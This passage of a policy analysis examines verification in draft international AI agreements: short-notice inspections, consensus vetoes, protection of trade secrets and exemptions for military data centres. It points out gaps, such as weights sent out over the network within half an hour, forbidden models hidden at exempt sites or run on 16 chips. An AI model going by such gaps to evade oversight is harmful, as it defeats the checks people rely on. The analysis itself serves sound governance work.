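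Both drafts allow short-notice inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and until then officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. This could work well for chips, which somebody has to carry out of the building, but someone could send a model's weights out over the network within the first half hour.

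The November draft also makes these inspections easier to block. It requires a consensus of the 15-member council, while the earlier text requires only a majority, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its intelligence services. The draft presumably includes this weakness because neither power would join an agreement it could not control.

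### Trade and state secrets

Checking a training run exposes some of a developer's most valuable information. For each run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see all the code and could examine the data, which might include medical records or classified documents. The November draft requires supervised access and a log of who looked at what, and it forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but these rules can't stop an inspector from remembering a new training method.

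The drafts allow different checks for sensitive sites such as military data centres, and the November draft suggests more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might see this as unfair. This arrangement would also give a state that wanted to keep a forbidden model an obvious place to hide it.

Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Under an agreement to delete weights, however, checks that exempt small users would also miss a developer running a hidden copy on 16 chips.
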